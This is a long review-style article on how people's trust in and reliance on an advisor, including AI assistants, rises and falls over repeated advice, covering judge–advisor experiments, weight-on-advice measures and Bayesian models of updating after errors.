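# How trust in an advisor grows and collapses over repeated advice

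## How researchers measure whether advice is followed

People repeatedly take advice from the same sources, such as a family doctor, a weather forecast, a colleague who knows the tax rules or an AI assistant. They use their experience of each consultation to decide how far to rely on the source next time, and a visible mistake can undo much of the trust they have built up. Psychologists have studied this learning for decades, first with human advisors and later with statistical algorithms, automated equipment and conversational AI. In much of this work, they want to know whether, when much depends on the answer, people will follow a source that has been right many times. Researchers measure whether people follow advice in several ways, which can give different results for the same behaviour.

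### One round of a judge–advisor experiment

In the standard experiment, called the judge–advisor system, an advisor makes a recommendation and a judge makes the final decision. The advisor may be a person, an algorithm or an AI system. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) gives a 2000 experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger as a typical example. Students, acting as judges, answered 15 questions about the dates of historical events, such as the year in which the Dead Sea scrolls were first discovered. For each question, the student gave an initial estimate. The experimenter then showed the student another estimate as advice, whether or not the student wanted it, and the student and advisor never spoke. The student then gave a final estimate, which could repeat the first, copy the advice or differ from both. Each student earned 12 shekels (about $3.60), plus one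 shekel for each estimate that was more accurate than average.

The three numbers from a round yield the field's most common measure:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a judge estimates the distance between two towns at 100 km, sees advice of 140 km and settles on 112 km. The judge has moved 12 of the 40 km between the two estimates, so the weight given to the advice is 12/40 = 0.3. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the advice, 0.5 if the judge moves halfway towards it, and 1 if the judge adopts it.

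The fraction is unreliable when the advice is close to the initial estimate. If the two are equal, the denominator is zero, and researchers cannot tell whether the judge kept the initial estimate or adopted the advice. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of advice taking by patients with schizophrenia, excluded 2.33% of answers for this reason. If the two differ only slightly, a slip of the hand can produce an extreme weight. With an initial estimate of 100 and advice of 102, a final estimate of 105 gives a weight of 2.5 and one of 99 gives −0.5. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, had people answer by moving a slider, and 26% of the weights fell outside the range from 0 to 1.

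Researchers usually truncate values outside the 0 to 1 range, counting those below 0 as 0 and those above 1 as 1. A judge who moves away from the advice is therefore recorded as having ignored it. This complicates research on lost trust, since people might actively reject advice from a discredited advisor.

These choices can change a result. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) compares forecasts that people revised after a recommendation from a company's AI system or from a personal one. Pooling all rounds, which gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the person's first forecast, produced weights of 0.65 for the company's system and 0.55 for the personal one. Averaging person by person, with small gaps excluded and ratios truncated, produced 0.38 and 0.41. The second method lowers both weights and reverses the order of the two advisors, although the pooled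 estimates were too imprecise to separate them firmly in any case. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, propose regression weights in place of the ratio. Love and colleagues favour a similar method, which plots how far a person moved against how far away the advice was over many rounds and uses the slope as the weight.

The plot also helps with a problem specific to repeated advice. Badly wrong advice tends to be further from the judge's own estimate than accurate advice, so a lower weight after an error could reflect the distance rather than damage to the advisor's reputation. Love and colleagues review three earlier experiments on distance. One found near advice more persuasive, one found far advice more persuasive, and one found no difference. In their own experiment, 89 participants estimated the proportions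 of blue and orange in a moving display. A constant proportional shift best described 77 of them in at least one of the two phases with accurate advice, but only 36 in both.

### Egocentric discounting

Judges typically move less than they should. The name for this is egocentric discounting: giving advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, in favour of one's own opinion. The claim needs a standard of how much weight is warranted, and Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive one. Assume that both estimates scatter independently around the true value, the judge's with error variance V(judge) and the advisor's with error variance V(advisor), where a larger variance means a less accurate source. The most accurate combination then gives the advice this weight:

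best weight on advice = V(judge) / [V(judge) + V(advisor)]

If the judge's and advisor's errors are independent and have equal variance, the best weight to give the advice is 0.5, because averaging partly cancels the errors. If the judge's error variance is three times the advisor's, the best weight is 0.75. If both tend to err in the same direction, averaging improves accuracy less because less of the error cancels.

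An influential review from 2006 put the usual weight at 0.2 to 0.3. The most recent pooled average, from a 2023 meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, is 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42), as reported by Løhre and Halkjelsvik. The meta-analysis covers 129 data sets and about 17,000 participants, and its tests for publication bias suggest that the true figure may be a little lower. The average was 0.32 when what judges had heard about the advisor suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it suggested middling advice and 0.48 when it suggested good advice.

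A low weight counts as discounting only if the relative accuracy of the advisor and the judge is known. By the formula, a weight of 0.48 is too low for an advisor who is more accurate than the judge, but 0.32 would be almost exactly right for an advisor with a little over twice the judge's error variance, and too high for a worse one. *Context of advice* reports an experiment in which the "advice" came from a random number generator, so any weight above zero was a mistake.

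*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists two mechanisms, which can operate together, that lead people to discount advice. One is anchoring, in which judges start from their initial estimate and adjust too little. The other is an asymmetry of information, in which judges know their own reasons but not the advisor's. This asymmetry may not fully explain the discounting, because experience with an advisor should then correct much of it, and Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) found that it persisted in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*. Their 89 participants judged the direction of moving dots alongside seven artificial advisors, 54 rounds with each, and saw the correct answer after every round. For each round, the researchers calculated the best use of everything the participant could know, including both parties' confidence and past accuracy.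 Participants adjusted to the different advisors but still overweighted their own judgments compared with this benchmark, especially with the better advisors. The bias persisted in a second experiment, even though participants also received a description of each advisor's accuracy and their own.

### Two decisions behind one average

Judges often keep their own estimate or adopt the advice entirely, so an average weight of 0.39 doesn't mean that each judge moves 39% of the way toward the advice. Bednarik and Schultze cite four experiments by Soll and Larrick in which judges chose one of the two estimates in close to half of cases, took the midpoint in about a fifth, and used some other weighting in the rest. A judge who keeps the initial estimate in 70% of rounds and fully adopts the advice in 30% has an average weight of 0.3 without ever moving 30% of the way.

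In *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) split the judge's response to advice into two steps. The judge first declines the advice (weight 0), adopts it (weight 1) or chooses to compromise. A judge who compromises then decides how far to move toward the advice. The average weight is the probability of adopting plus the product of the probability of compromising and the average weight among judges who compromise.

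If 40% of responses decline the advice, 10% adopt it and 50% compromise with an average move of 0.4, the overall weight is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. If the advisor then makes a bad mistake and the average drops to 0.2, either of two changes could explain the drop. The same people may still compromise but move only 0.2 of the way, so they all still heed the advisor, but half as much as before. Or half of the compromisers may have stopped heeding the advisor altogether while the rest move as far as before, which raises refusals from 40% to 65% and reduces compromises to 25%.

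An effect can occur in only one step of the two-step model. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed experiments on algorithm appreciation, the tendency to give the same advice more weight when it is attributed to an algorithm. They found the effect in the first step, where people were more likely to adopt "algorithmic" advice outright. People who compromised did not account for it. When the same model was fitted to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge–advisor studies, compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare. Results differed widely between studies, and in some, declining was more common than compromising.

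Part of the variation may come from how researchers measure the weight people give to advice. In Love and colleagues' data, the peaks at 0 and 1 appeared only after the weights were truncated, and most participants seemed to average steadily. This doesn't rule out Soll and Larrick's earlier finding, because their participants typed their answers and fewer than 5% of the weights needed truncating. Love and colleagues suggest that their uniform task, which showed the right answer each time, encouraged a steady strategy.

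Outside the laboratory, few people write down an estimate before they ask for advice, and doing so changes how they use the advice. In a calorie-estimation experiment, judges who had not first made an estimate were more willing to consider the advice and gave it more weight. In a probability-forecasting task, however, leaving out the first estimate introduced a hidden bias towards what people already believed, and their forecasts became less accurate. The weights measured in laboratories may therefore understate how far advice moves people in ordinary life, at least for some questions.

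### Switching, delegating and rating

In many decisions, the judge can't move partway toward the advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), the judge reads a profile of a person, makes a yes-or-no prediction with a confidence rating from 1 to 7, sees an AI system's prediction with an explanation, and then predicts and rates again. The usual measure for such decisions is the switch rate, the share of disagreements after which the judge ends up with the advisor's answer. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that some researchers instead count how often the judge's final answer matches the AI's. The two measures can differ greatly. If the judge and advisor disagree in 20 rounds out of 100 and the judge switches in 8 of them, the switch rate is 40% but the agreement rate is 88%, because the judge already agreed with the advisor in 80 rounds before seeing any advice.

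The same review defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. A high switch rate is therefore not good in itself, and researchers have to count switches separately for right and wrong advice.

Delegation goes further than switching because the judge hands over the whole decision, often before seeing the advice. The 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion, the preference for a human over an algorithm that does at least as well, used this kind of all-or-nothing choice. A small change in confidence can reverse such a choice while barely changing a weight. For example, a judge might estimate their own error variance at 100 and the advisor's at 96. By Bednarik and Schultze's formula, the advice should get a weight of 100/196, or 0.51. If the judge raises the advisor's figure to 104 after a mistake, the weight becomes 100/204, or 0.49. With an initial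 estimate of 100 and advice of 140, the final estimate falls from 120.4 to 119.6, a difference no experiment would detect. But a judge who had to choose one source outright would choose the advisor before the mistake and themselves after it. A choice between two nearly equal advisors can change just as easily.

A large loss of confidence can also leave the choice unchanged. If the judge's estimate of the advisor's variance rises from 20 to 80, the weight falls from 0.83 to 0.56, but the judge still chooses the advisor. An experiment that records only choices can therefore exaggerate a small change in confidence near the tipping point and miss a large one far from it.

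All of these measure reliance, meaning what the judge does with the advice. Trust is the judge's expectation that the advisor is competent and well-meaning, and researchers mostly measure it by asking for ratings. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. People can rely on an advisor they don't trust much. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants gave an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. This behaviour can be coherent. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes discounting to high confidence in one's own answer combined with low trust in the advice, which implies that a judge with no idea of the answer may follow a source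 he or she thinks is poor. A survey showing low trust in AI systems is therefore weak evidence that people will disregard them.

### Rounds with feedback and rounds without

A judge's ability to learn how accurate an advisor is depends heavily on feedback, meaning information about the correct answer from a source other than the advisor. Love and colleagues gave feedback after every round, showing the true proportion of colours and the errors in the judge's first answer, the advice and the judge's second answer. The advice was within 1.5 percentage points of the truth at first, then off by up to 10 points for twenty rounds, then accurate again. The average weight judges gave the advice fell from 0.57 to 0.32, then rose to only 0.46.

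Participants received the first bad recommendation before any feedback could expose it. They gave it an average weight of 0.50, compared with 0.59 for the advice in the previous round, a drop barely distinguishable from chance. Most of the decline came later, after they had seen the advisor make a mistake. Without feedback, they could have judged the advice only against their own estimates, and an advisor who disagrees may simply know more.

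In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants who received no feedback did not adjust their reliance to the assistant's quality, although their ratings of it did reflect its quality somewhat. Love and colleagues observe that most judge–advisor experiments provide no feedback. The pooled average of 0.39 therefore mainly reflects advice from advisors whose record the judge could not check, and it is a poor guide to how much people follow an advisor they have seen be right many times.

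## What theory says a track record should teach

A judge who gets feedback can keep count of how often the advisor has been right. Probability theory specifies how much each new result should change the judge's expectations, given what the judge believes about advisors. Without this benchmark, nobody can tell whether a person who gives up on an advisor after one mistake has overreacted.

### Counting right and wrong answers

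The simplest benchmark assumes that each piece of advice is either right or wrong and that the advisor's accuracy never changes. The judge starts out expecting an accuracy of p0 and holds that view as firmly as if it came from S past observations. After c correct and f wrong pieces of advice, the judge should expect this:

expected accuracy = (S × p0 + c) / (S + c + f)

The formula follows from Bayes' rule, which specifies how much new evidence should change a belief. In effect, the judge adds the imagined past answers to the real ones and calculates the share that were right.

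Suppose a judge expects an advisor's accuracy to be 0.8, and holds that expectation as firmly as if the advisor had already given eight right answers and two wrong ones. Ten correct answers in a row raise the expectation to 18/20, or 0.90. An eleventh correct answer would raise it to 19/21, or 0.905, while a wrong one would lower it to 18/21, or 0.857.

The error moves even an unbiased judge's belief nine times as far as the success would have, because someone who already expects nine right answers in ten learns little from another right one. The ratio is always the expected accuracy divided by the expected error rate, so it is 1 to 1 at an accuracy of 0.5 and 99 to 1 at 0.99. Yaniv and Kleinberger reported that advisors lose a good reputation faster than they gain one, and people often say that trust is easier to lose than to gain. Either observation is evidence of bias only if the loss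 is larger than this ratio warrants. By the same ratio, the judge needs nine correct answers in a row after the error to get back to 0.90.

An error lowers trust less when the record is longer. If the judge holds the expectation of 0.90 with the strength of 100 observations, one error lowers it to 90/101, or 0.891, a drop of less than one percentage point. Large drops are possible only early on, when the judge has little evidence. Counting therefore can't explain a collapse of trust in an advisor with a long good record, but it can explain a sudden change in behaviour. A judge who expects to be right 88% of the time alone would delegate to the advisor when the expectation is 0.90 and stop when it falls to 0.857.

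To apply the formula to real people, researchers need a value for S. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) obtained one by asking people how they would react, in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated AI assistant on ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, in which the assistant was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time. Before each task, participants estimated how likely the assistant was to be right, and what their estimate would be after one correct answer or one wrong one. The further apart the last two estimates are, the smaller S is. Someone who starts at 80% and would move to 82% or 73% has an S of about 10.

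After each round, participants saw the correct answer and stated their expectation again. Their expectations moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula required with S taken from their own forecasts.

That average hides a split much like the one between declining advice and compromising with it. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that 67.3% of reported expectations did not change after feedback. The rest moved about 95% as far as the benchmark required, although this figure is inflated because it leaves out the reports that did not move. Some of the unchanged reports may be reasonable, because few people would adjust a slider by half a point. But participants who never moved the slider ended up an average of about 30 points from the assistant's true accuracy, compared with about 21 for the others. This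 evidence points to slow learning rather than collapse, but ten rounds per task were too few to build up a long record for an error to destroy.

### When one error settles the matter

Counting treats accuracy as a matter of degree, but a judge may instead believe that advisors come in distinct types. Suppose an advisor is equally likely to be perfect or defective, and a defective one is right half the time. Each correct answer then doubles the odds that the advisor is perfect, because a perfect advisor is twice as likely to give it. After five correct answers the odds are 32 to 1, a probability of 32/33, or about 0.97. One error reduces that probability to zero, since a perfect advisor never errs.

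After one mistake, the accuracy the judge expects from the advisor falls from 98.5% to 50%. It would also fall to 50% if the mistake came after fifty correct answers, when the judge would be almost certain that the advisor was perfect. No number of later correct answers can raise it again. This collapse is entirely rational given what the judge believed at the start.

However, a single error destroys trust only if the judge believes that a good advisor never makes a mistake. If the judge expects a good advisor to be right 99% of the time, a good record again offers protection, and a longer one offers more. An error after five correct answers lowers the advisor's expected accuracy from 97% to 69%, but an error after ten lowers it only to about 96%. Whether a single error should destroy trust therefore depends largely on whether a good advisor could make that kind of error.

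### An experiment with perfect and defective advisors

In a Toulouse School of Economics working paper, *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026) tested how people value advisors of this kind. Their 307 participants guessed the colour of a ball that a computer drew from a jar of ten, most of them green and the rest blue. Each advisor, shown as a drawing of a robot, was equally likely to be perfect or defective. Each round had two periods, with the same advisor but a new draw. Advice was free in the first period, and participants could buy it in the second. A correct guess earned 500 points, worth €5 if the computer selected that round for payment.

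Participants in this design never saw a series of marked answers from one advisor, so the five-answer case above extends it. They learned whether their guesses were right, and whether the advisor was perfect, only after the second guess. When they decided whether to buy, they knew only whether the first advice had named the likelier colour. "Good experience" here means that the advice said green, and "bad experience" that it said blue.

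If six of the ten balls are green, a perfect advisor says green 60% of the time and a defective one 50% of the time, so green advice is itself slight evidence that the advisor is perfect. The table gives the chance that a single advisor is perfect after each kind of first advice, and the most a participant should pay for that advisor's second piece of advice. This maximum price is the gain in accuracy over always guessing green, multiplied by the 500-point reward.

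| Green balls in the jar | First advice | Chance the advisor is perfect | Value of second advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | Green | 0.55 | 86 points |
| 6 of 10 | Blue | 0.44 | 61 points |
| 7 of 10 | Green | 0.58 | 46 points |
| 7 of 10 | Blue | 0.38 | 0 points |

The experiment had six treatments. Four of them, with 208 participants, varied the number of green balls (six or seven) and the number of robots (one or two). The other two, with 99 participants, used one robot, and participants also estimated how likely it was to be perfect. In the first ten rounds, advice cost 5 points. In the last five, participants who wanted advice named the most they would pay, under rules that made it best to bid what the advice was worth to them.

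Purchases did not depend on the first advice in any treatment. In the basic one-robot treatments, participants bought advice in 55% of rounds with six green balls and 49% with seven, even though advice was worth its price of 5 points in three of the four cases in the table. Asking people about the robot's quality lowered these rates by about 8 percentage points. Bids did not depend on the first advice either. They averaged far more than 5 points among people who wanted to buy, so it is odd that so many others turned advice down at that price.

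Part of the explanation is that about half the participants drew no conclusion about the robot from its advice, rating it equally likely to be perfect whether it said green or blue. With seven green balls, the average difference between the two ratings was 4.8 points, compared with about 21 in the model. With six, there was no clear difference. Bregolin and colleagues did not pay participants for accurate beliefs, so some may have answered 50% to save effort. But even people who rated their robot more highly were no more likely to buy its advice.

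Many participants seemed to buy by habit. Depending on the treatment, between 22% and 34% always bought everything on offer or never bought anything. The rest tended to repeat their previous round's decision if their guess had been right, and were about equally likely to keep or change it if the guess had been wrong. This couldn't help them, because the advisors were new each round. When two robots disagreed, participants should have bought only from the one that had said green, but they mostly bought from both or neither.

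These results don't show how people respond to an advisor they have seen make a mistake. The clue was indirect, and people could notice it only by thinking about how often each type of robot would say green. Bregolin and colleagues point to a 2023 experiment by Meloso and colleagues in which people who assessed advisors also knew the true colour. Their assessments ranked the possible outcomes broadly as Bayes' rule would. Knowing the true colour may explain the difference, although the experiments also differed in other ways, including whether the advisors were human.

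### Giving bad news more weight

A judge may also give errors too much weight. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, modify the counting formula so that a success adds one amount to the tally of right answers and a failure adds another to the tally of wrong ones. Suppose our judge at 0.90, with a tally of 18 right and 2 wrong, now counts each new error twice. One error lowers the expectation to 18/22, or 0.818, instead of the 0.857 it would reach under equal weights. The drop is about 17 times the rise from a success, instead of 9 times. The judge then needs 18 correct answers to recover, instead of 9.

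The bias also does lasting damage. If the advisor's true reliability is r, the judge's trust eventually settles at this level:

long-run trust = r × success weight / [r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight]

Trust settles at r, the advisor's actual success rate, if successes and failures have equal weight. If failures count double, trust in an advisor that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.82 and stays below 0.90 even with more experience.

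Guo and Yang fitted their model to 39 people who watched for threats with the help of four simulated drones over 100 rounds. For most of them, the fitted weight was larger for failures than for successes. This could reflect a bias against errors, or it could reflect how people turn expected accuracy into a trust rating. Someone who correctly thinks a drone is right 80% of the time may rate their trust in it at only 0.6. The long-run formula would then give failures 2.7 times the weight of successes, even if the person had counted every success and failure correctly. The model also fitted some people badly, including four who reported almost no trust throughout.

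Under another common rule, the judge keeps no tally. After each answer, the judge moves the expectation a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 if the advice was right, or towards 0 if it was wrong. With a fraction of 0.1 for successes and 0.2 for errors, an expectation of 0.90 rises to 0.91 or falls to 0.72. The long-run average is again 0.82 for an advisor that is right 90% of the time. But the expectation never becomes harder to change, so an error after a thousand correct answers lowers it about as much as one after twenty.

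*Learning to Trust* (2026) estimates such fractions for people working with an AI system that states its confidence. When the system was overconfident, the fraction for general trust was 0.46 after errors and 0.29 after correct answers. Under the simple rule above, a fraction of 0.46 would lower an expectation of 0.90 to 0.49 in one step, though the paper's model also accounts for how much people heed the stated confidence. In another condition, trust moved more after correct answers, and in two others the fractions were closer to equal. *Learning to Trust* attributes these differences to how informative each outcome was, since a confident mistake is the best sign that a system is overconfident.

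Someone who believed that advisors were either perfect or defective would respond far more to an error than to a success, even without disliking bad news. A researcher who fitted separate weights for good and bad news to that person's answers would find an apparent bias. In their reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues compared 13 rules that predict a person's whole sequence of reported expectations. A rule in which expectations never change fitted best in 35.5% of cases, followed by a rule with separate fractions for good and bad news, at 26.1%. Plain counting fitted best in under 1%. The rule with separate fractions allows either kind of news to count for more, so its success doesn't show that errors generally did.

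### Suspecting that the advisor has changed

All the benchmarks so far assume a stable advisor. A real one may get new software, start using a less reliable source of information, or have a motive to mislead people once they trust it. Its old answers then become less relevant, so a sensible judge gives more weight to recent ones.

Letting the record fade makes a judge more sensitive to a late error. In a forgetting rule that Biswas and colleagues tested, each earlier answer loses a fixed share of its weight whenever a new one arrives. If the share is 10%, the whole record never counts for more than ten answers. For a judge who starts with an expectation of 0.8, held with the strength of 10 observations, and then sees 100 correct answers, an error lowers the expectation from 0.98 to 0.97 with full memory and from 0.90 to 0.85 with fading memory. The effect of that error also fades, and eventually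 disappears, as new answers arrive.

A judge can also allow directly for the possibility that the advisor has changed. Suppose an advisor is normally right 98% of the time, but before each answer it has a 1% chance of breaking, after which it is right only half the time. After a long run of correct answers, the judge puts the chance that it is broken at about 2% and expects an accuracy of 97%. One error raises the chance that it is broken to 34% and lowers expected accuracy for the next answer to 81%. If that answer is also wrong, the chance rises to 93% and expected accuracy falls to 53%. The judge can therefore forgive one error as probably bad luck, but take a second straight after it as a breakdown and give up on the advisor, without any emotional reaction to betrayal.

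### Telling the accounts apart

Every account here predicts that trust in an advisor with a good record falls more after an error than it rises after a success, so observing this pattern doesn't help us choose between them. A better test varies how many correct answers come before the first error. The table shows how many percentage points of expected accuracy the judge should lose at that error. It uses the starting values from the examples above and, for the fixed fractions, a starting expectation of 0.8.

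| What the judge does or believes | Loss after 5 correct answers | Loss after 50 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counts right and wrong answers equally | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Counts each error twice | 10.2 | 3.1 |
| Moves by a fixed fraction (0.1 up, 0.2 down) | 17.6 | 20.0 |
| Thinks the advisor is perfect or defective | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| Suspects that the advisor may have broken | 15.6 | 15.8 |

If people judge an advisor by counting good and bad advice, even if they weight the two unequally, a long good record should limit how much trust the advisor loses after a mistake. If it doesn't, people are either using a rule that gives new advice the same weight however long the record is, or considering what type of advisor they have and whether the advisor has changed. The size of the loss is weaker evidence of how people judge, because it depends on the starting values.

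How trust recovers after an error also helps distinguish the accounts, if judges then get enough good advice. Counting predicts a slow recovery, a belief in perfect advisors predicts none, and forgetting predicts a full one. A partial recovery over a short period is harder to interpret. The incomplete recovery in Love and colleagues' experiment could reflect a grudge or a fair count that still includes the twenty rounds of poor advice.

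The order of errors matters only under some accounts. Suppose an advisor gives eighteen right answers and two wrong ones, with the errors coming either tenth and twentieth or nineteenth and twentieth. A judge who counts right and wrong answers ends with the same expectation in both cases, even if errors carry double weight. With the chances given earlier, the expectation of a judge who suspects a breakdown ends at about 81% in the first case and 53% in the second.

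Researchers need to build these contrasts into an experiment, because ordinary sequences of answers rarely reveal which rule a person is using. Biswas and colleagues checked this by simulating ten-round records from several known rules and trying to identify the rule behind each record. They succeeded for 60% of the records from a rule with no change in belief, 40% of those from a rule with separate fractions for good and bad news, and only 4% of those from a forgetting rule that also let people underweight evidence.

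## Experiments with human advisors over many rounds

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much weight judges gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. Judges formed opinions of their advisors quickly and revised them asymmetrically, which suggested that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. Yaniv and Kleinberger connected this to the negativity effect, the tendency to give bad traits more weight than good ones when forming an impression of someone.

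Counting right and wrong answers equally can produce both the speed and the asymmetry, so neither is evidence of bias by itself. A fairer test compares two advisors whose quality changes midway in opposite directions. One is right in 15 of the first 20 rounds and 5 of the next 20, and the other is right in 5 and then 15. Suppose a judge's trust in each advisor starts at 0.5, with the weight of 10 earlier observations. If the judge counts all answers equally, trust in the declining advisor falls from 0.67 to 0.50 in the second half and trust in the improving one rises from 0.33 to 0.50, a change of 17 points in each case. If the judge counts errors twice, the declining advisor loses 21 points and the improving one gains 13, a gap that would be evidence of bias.

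### Optimism that outlasts the evidence

Some advisors keep a better reputation than they deserve. In Leong and Zaki's *Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking*, 26 people watched three "financial advisors", each shown as a photograph of a man's face, predict whether a fictitious stock would rise or fall. The advisors were right 75%, 50% and 25% of the time, which participants had to find out for themselves. Before each prediction, participants bet 10 points, worth 10 cents, for or against the advisor, and then saw the prediction and the outcome. Because the bet came first, it reflected their opinion of the advisor, not of the stock. After 36 bets on each advisor, they predicted another stock themselves, each time with a recommendation from one of the three, and received 72 recommendations from each advisor in total.

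Participants bet for the best advisor 84% of the time, the middle one 67% and the worst one 23%. Betting for the middle advisor did not hurt their results, since betting against him would have won just as often. Later, they took his recommendation 68% of the time, which did hurt their results because his advice was no better than a coin toss, while the stock's recent trend was modestly predictive. At the end they estimated his accuracy at 58%.

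Leong and Zaki explain this optimism by assuming that people expect too much of advisors at the start and discount evidence that contradicts their expectations. They estimated the starting expectation from the bets, using a distribution whose two parameters work like the imagined right and wrong answers in the counting formula. The best-fitting values averaged 3.2 right and 2.0 wrong. This amounts to an expected accuracy of 0.62 (95% credible interval 0.55 to 0.70), held about as firmly as if it came from five observations. The fitting procedure favoured moderate values, so the estimate of how firmly people held this expectation is less certain than the finding that they started out optimistic.

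An expectation that weak could not have lasted on its own. By the end, participants had seen the middle advisor make 108 predictions, about half of them right. If they had simply counted right and wrong predictions, their expectation would have fallen to (3.2 + 54)/(5.2 + 108), or 0.51.

The other assumption, confirmation bias, keeps the expectation up. To learn from an error, an unbiased judge considers each accuracy *a* that the advisor might have, and how likely an advisor that accurate would be to make an error, which is 1 − *a*. In Leong and Zaki's model, a judge who expects an accuracy above 0.5 blends this with the likelihood of the success that he or she expected:

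bias = expected accuracy − 0.5

perceived likelihood of the error = (1 − bias) × (1 − *a*) + bias × *a*

When the expected accuracy is 0.5, the bias is zero and the judge learns fully from the error. As the expected accuracy approaches 1, the bias approaches 0.5. The formula then gives 0.5 regardless of the advisor's accuracy, so the judge learns nothing from the error.

For someone who starts at 0.62, the first error lowers the expectation to 0.55, compared with 0.52 for an unbiased judge. The difference is much larger for an advisor who has earned more trust. The judge in the earlier counting example, whose expectation fell from 0.90 to 0.857 after one error, would drop only to 0.898 with this bias, while another success would still raise the expectation to 0.905. The error moves the judge less than half as far as the success, the reverse of Yaniv and Kleinberger's asymmetry. (These figures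 leave out a further part of the model, which gives recent answers more weight.)

The model with confirmation bias fitted 19 of the 26 participants better than the same model without the bias, but the advantage was small. On average, the biased model gave a probability of 0.65 to the bets people made, and the unbiased model gave 0.62.

In a second experiment, Leong and Zaki set 30 people's starting expectations by giving them star ratings for four advisors and saying that the ratings reflected past performance. Two of the advisors, one with three stars and one with two, were both right half the time. Participants bet for the three-star advisor 76% of the time and the two-star advisor 42%. When they later made their own predictions, they followed the three-star advisor's recommendations 74% of the time and the two-star advisor's 48%. After 56 predictions from each, they still rated the three-star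 advisor 57% accurate and the two-star advisor 50%. If they had simply counted right and wrong predictions, beginning from the fitted starting expectations, the difference would have been 2 or 3 points.

This persistence may be rational. A participant who believed the ratings might have assumed that they summarised hundreds of earlier predictions, in which case 56 more should change little. But the experiment shows that a modest opening reputation can prevent the mistake, since participants recognised that a useless advisor was useless when it started with two stars.

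Ratings from earlier users are one way to supply such a reputation. In a third experiment, one group of online participants rated the advisors, and a second group saw the average ratings before starting. The first group gave the 50% advisor 2.97 stars out of 5 and bet for him 58% of the time. The second group bet for him 65% of the time. Leong and Zaki conclude that the ratings passed on the first group's optimism and exaggerated it. But 2.97 is almost the midpoint of a one-to-five scale, a fair rating for an advisor who is right half the time. The second group may have read three stars as a recommendation. They later gave him a lower rating themselves, 2.68.

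There are several reasons why optimism about an advisor can last in some cases and an advisor's reputation can collapse quickly in others. Participants stayed optimistic about the advisor with a mixed record, but they soon bet against the one who was usually wrong. Stock prices are also hard to predict, so even a good forecaster will often be wrong, and people can easily blame each error on bad luck. An error on a factual question that an expert should be able to answer is harder to excuse.

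The confirmation-bias model could also account for both findings, because its bias reverses once a judge expects an advisor to be wrong more often than right. The judge then discounts the advisor's successes because they are surprising. If the judge's expectation of a correct answer has fallen to 25%, with a weight equivalent to 20 observations, a success would raise it by 3.6 percentage points without the bias but only 1.2 with it. The model therefore predicts that judges are slow to lose trust in an advisor and slow to regain it. Each of Leong and Zaki's advisors kept the same accuracy throughout, so they didn't test this prediction on an advisor who changed.

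### Learning from agreement

Participants in those experiments saw the outcome of every prediction. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) asked how people judge an advisor when they never learn the right answer. They propose that people rely on their own opinions instead, trusting the advisor more after agreement and less after disagreement, with larger changes when they were confident in their own opinion.

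In their first experiment, 46 people saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and judged which held more. A program adjusted the difficulty so that everyone answered correctly about 70% of the time. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a scale, heard a recorded voice give the opinion of one of four virtual advisors, and then answered again. Two of the advisors were right 80% of the time and two 60%. In each pair, one was always right when she said she was sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to her accuracy. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The rest learned only their own overall score at the end of each block.

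Across the two groups, participants placed more trust in advisors who were more accurate or whose confidence was informative, and changed their answers more in response to them. Pescetelli and Yeung found no reliable difference between participants with and without feedback, but with 23 people in each group, they could have missed a moderate one. Among participants without feedback, the advisor's accuracy clearly affected how much they changed their answers, but its effect on their trust ratings was not statistically significant.

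Agreement can stand in for feedback because two people who are both usually right will often give the same answer. If they judge independently and there are only two options, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = (judge's accuracy × advisor's accuracy) + (judge's error rate × advisor's error rate)

A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate advisor in 62% of rounds and with a 60% accurate one in 54%, so a 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. Even a perfect advisor would agree with the judge only 70% of the time, so a judge who took agreement as a direct measure of accuracy could never discover that an advisor was more accurate than the judge.

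The judge's confidence helps with both problems. In rounds where the judge is right 95% of the time, the two advisors agree with the judge at rates of 77% and 59%, which reveals most of the real difference between them. In rounds where the judge is right only 55% of the time, the rates are 53% and 51%, and the judge learns almost nothing. It therefore makes sense for the judge to give more weight to agreement and disagreement in the confident rounds. But a judge who is guessing in every round will agree with all advisors half the time, however good they are, so the method fails when people most need advice. This may be one reason why participants without feedback in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* did not adjust their reliance to the assistant's quality.

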